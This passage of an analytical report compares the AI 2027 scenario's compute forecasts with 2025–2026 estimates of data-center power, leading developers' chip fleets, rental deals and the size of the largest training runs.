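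Developers also try again in friendlier places, and many withdraw before a vote so that other counties can't point to a rejection. This gets harder as opposition spreads. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states and moratorium proposals in 14. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Because the first chips at a new site usually start running more than a year after construction begins, the new restrictions will mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later.

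### Can money shorten the wait?

Dean and Patel argue that people overestimate the power problem. If generation is 7 percent of a data center's cost, doubling what a company pays for it raises the total by only 7 percent. If buyers paid an extra $100 billion for 100 GW of turbines, they would cover 20 years of the three largest manufacturers' investment at the current rate, which is enough to pay for new factories.

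A 1 GW data center contains $18 to $21 billion worth of chips, which lose about $500 to $580 million in value each month if they last three years. Doubling the cost of generation adds about $2.1 billion. If the chips would otherwise sit unused, getting power about four months sooner would offset that cost.

So far, higher prices haven't shortened the queue. GE Vernova raised its prices by about half, and its backlog still grew by 6 GW in three months. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place. These deposits help richer companies get equipment before poorer ones, but they don't increase the supply until manufacturers expand, which takes two to three years.

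It's too early to say Dean and Patel were wrong about new factories, since they wrote in 2025 and most of the expansion they had in mind couldn't have finished yet. Paying more already works for individual AI companies, which can buy fuel cells, smaller turbines or Chinese transformers, as SpaceXAI probably did. Money helps much less when a permit is missing, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

### Which limit came first

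Worldwide, the supply of chip components probably limited computing power before electricity did, so more electricity couldn't have produced many more chips in 2025 or 2026. Memory makers sold everything they could make, and the world stock of chips grew slightly faster than Dean had forecast. If power had been scarcer than chips, buyers would have run out of places to install chips and ordered fewer.

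Some evidence suggests that power was the limit. In late 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. Some of the 2026 stock of chips could also be in storage waiting for power, but nobody publishes a count. Limits can also differ between companies. Meta was short of power at Hyperion in the same months that other buyers were competing for memory.

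Aschenbrenner was therefore right that power would be the hardest thing to find for a giant site, but the difficulty didn't stop the largest site from reaching 1 GW on his schedule. Developers went where they could get power soonest. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data-center construction, according to Vincent (2026) in *CBRE*. Only 1.4 percent of the space in the main US markets was vacant, so data centers were filling almost as fast as developers could open them. Vincent's *Reports* (2026), a second roundup of industry research, found that construction and investment were still accelerating in August despite shortages of power and workers.

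Moving will help less with the sites due in 2028, because they are larger and more of them depend on a single gas plant or pipeline. Hyperion and the New Mexico site alone should need about 4.7 GW when finished, and the buildings at both are likely to be ready before the power is.

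## How much computing power the leading company has

OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 GW. AI 2027 forecast 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW for OpenBrain at that date. Power capacity grew on schedule or slightly early, but the chip count was three to four months late. The forecast of 6 GW for OpenBrain at the end of 2026 also looks roughly right, though nobody has published a measurement to confirm it yet.

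### Why OpenBrain grows faster than the world

Dean forecast that the leading company's fleet would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years, because the world stock would grow and the company's share of it would also grow by half each year. Dean put OpenAI's share at 5 percent at the end of 2024 and forecast that the leader's share would reach 9 percent in the second half of 2025, 14 percent in the year from April 2026, and 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027.

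Dean expected the share to grow because he thought AI companies would earn tens of billions of dollars a year and outbid everyone else for chips. He also expected Google and Meta to move their own chips from advertising and other products to advanced AI. He estimated that both used about 30 percent of their fleets for advanced AI in 2024, and forecast that Google would use 90 percent and Meta 80 percent by the end of 2027. He used OpenAI as the leader only for illustration, and suggested reading "leading AI company" as any of the top one to three.

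### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's fleet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the computing power each developer can use, whoever owns the chips. It leaves out chips that a developer's parent company rents to others.

OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures are very likely IT power. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, then divides the power by what each type of chip needs. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

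OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e by December, almost the same as the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

The Anthropic estimate starts from a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number, because it was arguing that its rival was short of computing power. But Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller fleet. The bill may have been low because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because its chips were cheaper. About half its power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt.

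Epoch AI has to guess how much of Google's much larger fleet is used by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 percent were running. Its chief financial officer said that around half its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall. Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's chips is similarly hard to estimate, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram use about half of them. SpaceXAI is the best documented of the five because satellite images and SpaceX's filings are available.

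The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. Epoch AI (2026) calculates the ranges by running each model many times with different plausible inputs and discarding the top and bottom 5 percent of results. The power figures for DeepMind and Meta are rough conversions from their chips, and SpaceXAI's comes mostly from its two Memphis sites.

| Developer | H100e | 90% range | IT power | Share of all chips sold |
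|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 GW | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.6 GW | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 GW | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.1 GW | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 0.7 GW | 3% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000 H100e, which doesn't change the ranking.

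### Late 2025: enough power, too few chips

AI 2027's forecast of 2 GW for OpenBrain was for facility power, which includes cooling. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW probably excludes it. With cooling, OpenAI's data centers needed about 2.3 to 2.7 GW, which put the company one and a half to three months ahead of the forecast, based on the threefold growth AI 2027 expected for 2026. There is about a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figure was already for facility power, in which case the company was on schedule.

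The chip count was three and a half months late, with a range of one to seven months. Of the five developers, only DeepMind has a range that reaches 2.5 million H100e, and only at the very top. Epoch AI's count for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25 percent, to almost 2.2 million H100e, which would make it less than two months late.

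OpenAI had more power and fewer chips than AI 2027 forecast, so it needed more power per chip. AI 2027's figures work out to 800 watts per H100e. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,090 watts of IT power per H100e, or 1,300 to 1,500 watts with cooling.

The mix of chips doesn't explain this. Excluding a few older chips, about 37 percent of OpenAI's computing power came from the H100 and 63 percent from the B200 generation. At Dean's wattages for the H100 and B200, that mix would average 800 watts per H100e, the same as in the story. So AI 2027 was right about which chips the leader would have, but underestimated how much electricity they would use.

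### The path to 6 GW

No one has published a count of OpenAI's or Anthropic's computing fleet for late 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for each company by the end of the year. In October, the newsletter Measured AI projected 5 GW for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026).

The next table converts these forecasts into numbers of chips, assuming that new chips need 850 to 1,000 watts of IT power per H100e. The DeepMind and Meta rows assume that Google and Meta own the same shares of the world's chips as in 2025 and divide them the same way. Only the SpaceXAI row is based on hardware whose location is known.

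| Developer | H100e, end of 2026 | IT power | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.4–6.6 million | 5–6 GW | 11–16% |
| Anthropic | 5–6.5 million | 5–6 GW | 10–15% |
| Google DeepMind | about 4.3 million (2.9–6.4) | about 4 GW | 9–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 2 million, plus rented chips | about 2 GW | 4–5% |
| SpaceXAI | at most 1.2 million | at most 1 GW | at most 3% |

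If the outside forecasts are right, OpenAI needs 6 to 8.4 GW including cooling, which is on time or up to four months early. Its chip count would reach the 6.3 million H100e that 6 GW implies in AI 2027 within two months of the forecast date. The gap between the power and chip timings is smaller than in 2025 because the later AI 2027 figures use 950 watts per H100e instead of 800, and because newer chips do more computing per watt.

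Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent almost exactly the forecast amount in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much.

The estimate of 5 to 6 GW may be too high, though. OpenAI and Anthropic together would have to get about 40 percent of all the AI chips that started running in 2026, up from about 20 percent in 2025. OpenAI would have to add at least 3.1 GW in one year, but the three largest sites it is known or likely to use (Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites) added at most 1.3 GW. The rest would have to come from many smaller data centers. If OpenAI got nothing beyond those three sites, it would have about 3.2 GW of IT power and be three to five months late.

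The doubt is greater for Anthropic. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.3 to 1.7 million H100e, so Anthropic would have had to triple its fleet in about seven months. But it was growing very quickly. Its amended prospectus puts short-term computing alone at $5.0 billion for a single quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

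### Is computing power concentrating in a few developers?

Dean's forecasts for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the advanced AI work at Google and Meta add up to 21 percent of the world stock at the end of 2024 and about 65 percent at the end of 2027. If that share grew at a constant rate, it would be 31 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five had 22 percent of all chips sold by the end of 2024 and 30 percent a year later.

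OpenAI's share alone grew from under 6 percent to almost 9 percent of the world stock of computing power, a factor of 1.5, as Dean assumed. Its fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 rather than the forecast 3.4-fold, but only because the world stock tripled.

This is one of the most accurate parts of AI 2027, although the figures for DeepMind and Meta are too uncertain to be strong evidence. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which are better documented, rose from 12 to 18 percent. Shares are larger if only running chips are counted, and Epoch AI gives OpenAI 10 to 15 percent on that basis at the end of 2025. Dean's 9 percent is a share of all chips, running or not, so it should be compared with the lower figures.

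For 2026, the estimates in the table above would give the five developers 40 to 46 percent of all chips sold, compared with about 45 percent in Dean's projection. OpenAI's share would be 11 to 16 percent, which is consistent with the 14 percent Dean projected. Both results depend on the doubtful 5 to 6 GW forecasts.

Dean's forecast for Google is the least likely to come true. Google expects just over half its machine-learning capacity to serve Cloud customers in 2026. Some of those customers use Google's own models, but many, including Anthropic, rent chips for other work. Google can't devote 90 percent of its chips to its own advanced AI while it runs a rental business of that size.

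The leader's share also can't keep growing by half each year, since it would rise from 9 percent in 2025 to about 65 percent in 2030. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the largest developers will run out of other people's chips to take over, after which their fleets can grow only as fast as world production. If production alone had to sustain fourfold growth, spending on chips and data centers, already near $1 trillion, would have to more than double every year.

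### Renting from rivals

AI 2027 did not anticipate how readily AI developers would rent computing power to each other. Dean assumed that xAI would use every chip it owned. But in May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet five months earlier.

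Anthropic had signed more deals with SpaceX by October, bringing the total with the May agreement to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing power is delivered. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e) from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. At Google's price, Anthropic's monthly payments would cover about 940,000 H100e, more than half of the 1.75 million at both Colossus sites in November. SpaceXAI could therefore have much less than the 1.2 million H100e in the table for its own models.

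Google's price for these chips works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of a long contract in August 2025. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its fleet within a few months.

Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. Its prospectus warns that they could put their own needs first when chips are scarce, and could learn about its plans from its orders.

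For forecasters, all this renting means that a developer's fleet can change much faster than anyone can build a data center.

### Does the leader own its data centers?

Dean expected the leading company to decide to build its own data centers in late 2026 and 2027, once its revenue reached a rate of $50 billion a year. He thought the company would own about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

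Anthropic's revenue came early, passing a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, but the company still owns very little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and had $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't started. At the typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, $482 million would build about 16 MW.

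Anthropic is moving closer to owning its computing power with a program called Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips itself and puts them in data centers that partners run for it alone, instead of renting computing power from a cloud company. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. Parekh writes that Anthropic has begun buying Google's chips outright, but the prospectus describes leases, including one with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Leasing lets developers and their lenders pay for the buildings and Anthropic secure space before it commits to chips.

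OpenAI also continues to rent data centers and chips. Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's New Mexico project (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*). In August 2026, OpenAI leased a planned 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November, it signed a six-year contract for 457 MW of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

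A 3.2 GW project in Georgia may be an exception. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, reports that OpenAI itself is paying that amount for it. A site that size should cost about $96 billion, most of it for chips, so $30 billion would roughly cover the buildings and power. OpenAI could end up owning the data center and renting the chips.

Dean was right that the leaders would want more control over their data centers in late 2026. So far they have gained it through leases, and neither company looks likely to reach 6 percent ownership by the end of 2027.

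### Company targets for 2027 and later

OpenAI's target for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, compared with 10 GW for AI 2027's OpenBrain. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI aims for 30 GW by 2030 and expects Anthropic to have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. Measured AI projects 9.5 GW for Anthropic in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Anthropic has contracts for about 15 GW in total.

OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW in the United States. The 10 GW refers to signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and most of the capacity doesn't exist yet. OpenAI also raised its planned spending on computing from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for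 compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

In September, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 chips by the end of 2026, for a total of 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). If most of the 1.44 million are B200-class chips, that is more than 3 million H100e. But at the end of November, the two Colossus sites had little more than half of that.

Even if OpenAI meets its 2027 power target, it could miss the 15 to 20 million H100e that Dean forecast for the leading company. Suppose OpenAI starts with 6 million H100e on 5.5 GW of IT power and grows to 11 GW. If the new chips need 850 watts per H100e, like those at today's large Nvidia sites, it would have about 12.5 million H100e in total. If they need 420 watts, as Epoch AI's projections imply for Fairwater Wisconsin's 2028 buildings, it would have about 19 million.

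## The size of the largest training runs

OpenAI's total computing power has grown about as fast as AI 2027 forecast, but its training runs have grown much more slowly than forecast. The largest run with a public estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used a little under 10²⁷ FLOP. AI 2027 forecast a run of that size by May 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026.

### How to calculate the size of a run

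The calculation is a single multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

AI 2027 claims that OpenBrain's late-2025 data centers could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days, which is right for the fleet it describes. That fleet of 2.5 million H100e has a combined peak of 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 150 days (about 13 million seconds). At the 30 to 40 percent of peak that Dean assumed, the total is 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁸. OpenAI's real fleet at the time, about 1.74 million H100e, could have performed 0.7 to 0.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days, but only if OpenAI had shut down ChatGPT and every experiment for the whole period.

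The total also depends on whether one counts 16-bit calculations, as Dean does, or 8-bit ones. The same chips running for the same time can perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision or 4 × 10²⁸ at 8-bit. Estimates of real runs often omit which count was used, and at the fivefold yearly growth Dean forecast, a factor of two equals about five months of growth.

Outsiders seldom know how many chips a developer used or for how long. They can instead estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, since training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. When that information is also missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores. It estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus this way and labels the figure "low-precision".

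### The runs in AI 2027

The third column shows how much computing power Dean expected the leading company to use for training in each period.

| Model | Training period | H100e used for training | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
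| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 2.3 million | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 2.9 million | 10²⁸ more |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 come from further training of the large 2026 model, because Dean expected no big new pretraining runs in 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. All the chips in the third column train one model, for eight months in Agent-1's case and a full year in Agent-2's.

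### What developers have trained

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run was half the size of Agent-0's and about seven months behind Dean's curve. It was an eighth the size of the run for Agent-1, which Dean expected to finish in February 2026.

In October, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an article from The New York Times, estimated that Astra's training took almost 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 million times as much as GPT-1's. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the estimate for Astra must be between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10²⁷. The underlying numbers come from Epoch AI, according to Parekh.

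OpenAI's disclosures about the hardware fit that estimate. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called Astra its largest run ever and said it used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put the number at about 100,000 and identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. That many chips have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 30 to 40 percent of peak, they would need 104 to 154 days to reach the estimated total. Outside estimates usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), so Astra's run would be normal or a little long.

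PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* took Huang to mean 100,000 server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that would be 7.2 million chips, or 18 million H100e, nearly as much computing power as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's training runs seem to be smaller. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the article also discloses that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. An Anthropic employee later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer reinforces what worked.

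Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could have used more compute. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5. For the Opus 4 models, he now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under Anthropic's ceiling.

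| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's working figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 0.9–1.0 × 10²⁷ | outside estimate |

Training compute at OpenAI therefore grew by a factor of 43 to 48 in the four years after GPT-4, or about 2.6-fold a year. The trend that Aschenbrenner extrapolated would have produced 100-fold growth over the same period. Astra is about eight months behind his table, though in his text he allowed until the end of 2027. It is even further behind Epoch AI's faster trend. However, GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, which makes growth measured from it look slower.

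### What the sites could have trained

The eight buildings at Stargate Abilene together hold about 400,000 Blackwell chips, with a combined peak of 10²¹ FLOP per second. A 100-day training run at 40 percent of that peak would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times Astra's total. Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time if a single company had the whole site.

Abilene was much smaller when Astra was in training. The two buildings running in April 2026 had room for only about 100,000 Blackwell chips. OpenAI could have given Astra every chip at the site for the first part of the run and still ended up with the total Bhatia reports, so it did not necessarily leave three quarters of Abilene idle or use it for something else.

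The exact dates of the run aren't public. On 12 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the model the company was training at Abilene would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, an online timeline, suggests he meant GPT-6. He could have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also trained there, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

In late 2025 the largest site had more room to spare. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. That is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the size of Grok 4's run. (Lee's figure implies that the chips reach nearly half their peak speed. At 40 percent it would be closer to 1.3 × 10²⁷.)

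No single site could have trained Agent-1 on Dean's schedule. New Carlisle was among the largest sites throughout the eight months he gave for the run, and it grew from 300,000 to 471,000 H100e in that time. Running constantly at 30 to 40 percent of peak, it would have produced 2.2 to 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of February 2026, well short of the 4 × 10²⁷ needed for Agent-1.

### Why the runs were smaller than forecast

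AI companies don't publish the details of their training, as Bhatia notes, so a secret run for Google's Gemini 4 or one of the newer Grok models could be larger than Astra's. OpenAI has ruled out a larger run of its own, at least up to September, by calling Astra its largest. Even a secret run at Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, would have come late. Using the whole site from mid-June to mid-November would have yielded less than 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Anthropic was renting part of it by then.

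The more important reason is that developers give any one model a much smaller share of their chips than Dean assumed. Astra's 100,000 chips equal 250,000 H100e. OpenAI's whole fleet in mid-2026 was probably between 2.4 and 3.4 million H100e, so the run used about 7 to 11 percent of it. Dean assumed that Agent-2 would use 36 percent of its developer's fleet for more than twice as long. The differences in share and duration account for nearly all of the twentyfold gap between Astra and Agent-2.

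The rest of the fleet has plenty to do. Dean's breakdown for 2025 can be set against what is known of OpenAI's spending:

| Use | Dean's forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% |
| Serving customers | 30% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% |
| Research experiments | 5% |
| AI doing research work | 3% |
| Monitoring | 2% |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, so serving users took far more than 30 percent. Most of its 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other developers show the same pattern. If that was still true in 2025, final runs got less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Some of what Epoch AI counts as research may be what Dean calls synthetic data, but 5 percent for experiments was still much too low.

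Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. OpenAI had learned to get large gains from post-training and didn't think it had time to do the same with a bigger model. The prediction in the title was correct, since Astra's run was larger than any before it.

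OpenAI also had trouble with pretraining. Each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-4.5, the big model before it, disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then could scale up quickly because it had unused computing power. This would explain both the missing runs of 2025 and the jump to Astra.

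Uncounted reinforcement learning can't explain much of the missing compute, because Dean's totals and Anthropic's ceiling both include it, and Bhatia describes the Astra figure as a total. But reinforcement learning may lower the totals, because chips perform fewer operations per hour during it than in pretraining. They spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at a task, and memory limits how fast they can do that.

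None of this fully explains why Anthropic's training runs weren't larger. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100e for 100 days, which is 2.4 percent of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The New Carlisle data center alone could have handled a run more than ten times as large. I think the reason is that smaller models cost less to serve, and Anthropic has more demand than it can easily meet.

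Better methods also let a smaller run match a larger one. Nesov estimates that techniques that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third, so a model as good as Fable 5 would now need 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise attributes much of the recent acceleration to efficiency rather than the amount of compute.

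backslashN finds this alarming, because several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large clusters, and 29,000 H100e is a small one. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need.

The training runs in Dean's forecast were also too long. A developer that waits a few months can start with faster chips and better methods, so at some point a longer run stops being worthwhile. Epoch AI found that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips, including chips at several sites.

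### Training across several sites

Fiber-linked campuses like OpenBrain's can work as one cluster. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and after every step the sites exchange and average their corrections to the model.

If a model with a trillion parameters is trained across several sites, each site has to send 16 trillion bits per step, at 16 bits per parameter. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second. That adds 8 percent to a 20-second step, or less if the chips keep calculating during the exchange. Distance adds little delay, since light in a fiber covers the roughly 1,100 kilometers between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin in about 6 milliseconds. Reliability is the harder problem, because a fault at one site can leave the chips at every other site idle.

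Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Both runs were smaller than Astra's, for which OpenAI named only the Texas site. OpenAI could still have done some of Astra's reinforcement learning elsewhere, because chips that are only generating the model's attempts at tasks need to exchange much less data.

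Microsoft has built the closest thing to OpenBrain's network. Its two linked Fairwater sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, if the Wisconsin building's chips are as efficient as those in Atlanta. At 40 percent of peak, they could do about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Both sites reached their present size by mid-June 2026, so they could have finished a run as large as Agent-1's by late September, seven months after Dean's date. There is no sign that Microsoft or OpenAI attempted one.

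Google's approach works over shorter distances. Its New Albany and Columbus campuses in Ohio together have 636 MW of IT power, the same as Fairwater Atlanta.

### The runs due in early 2027

Huang wrote that 400,000 chips were "coming online next" for OpenAI, almost exactly the number Abilene holds with all eight buildings running. If OpenAI started a run on the whole site at the beginning of November, it could reach 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by about 9 February 2027. That run would be nearly as large as Agent-1's, but a year later than AI 2027 forecast.

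According to Nesov, Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run until January 2027 as part of a voluntary effort to slow down. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither forecast allowed for a developer deliberately delaying a run in these years.

Training a model with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, as AI 2027 forecasts for Agent-2, is almost certainly out of reach. A developer starting today would have to use about 5 million H100e on one model until the end of that month. That is at least three quarters of the computing power that outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have. Once complete, the Fairwater Wisconsin data center should be able to perform most of that training alone, about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to be finished until May 2028.
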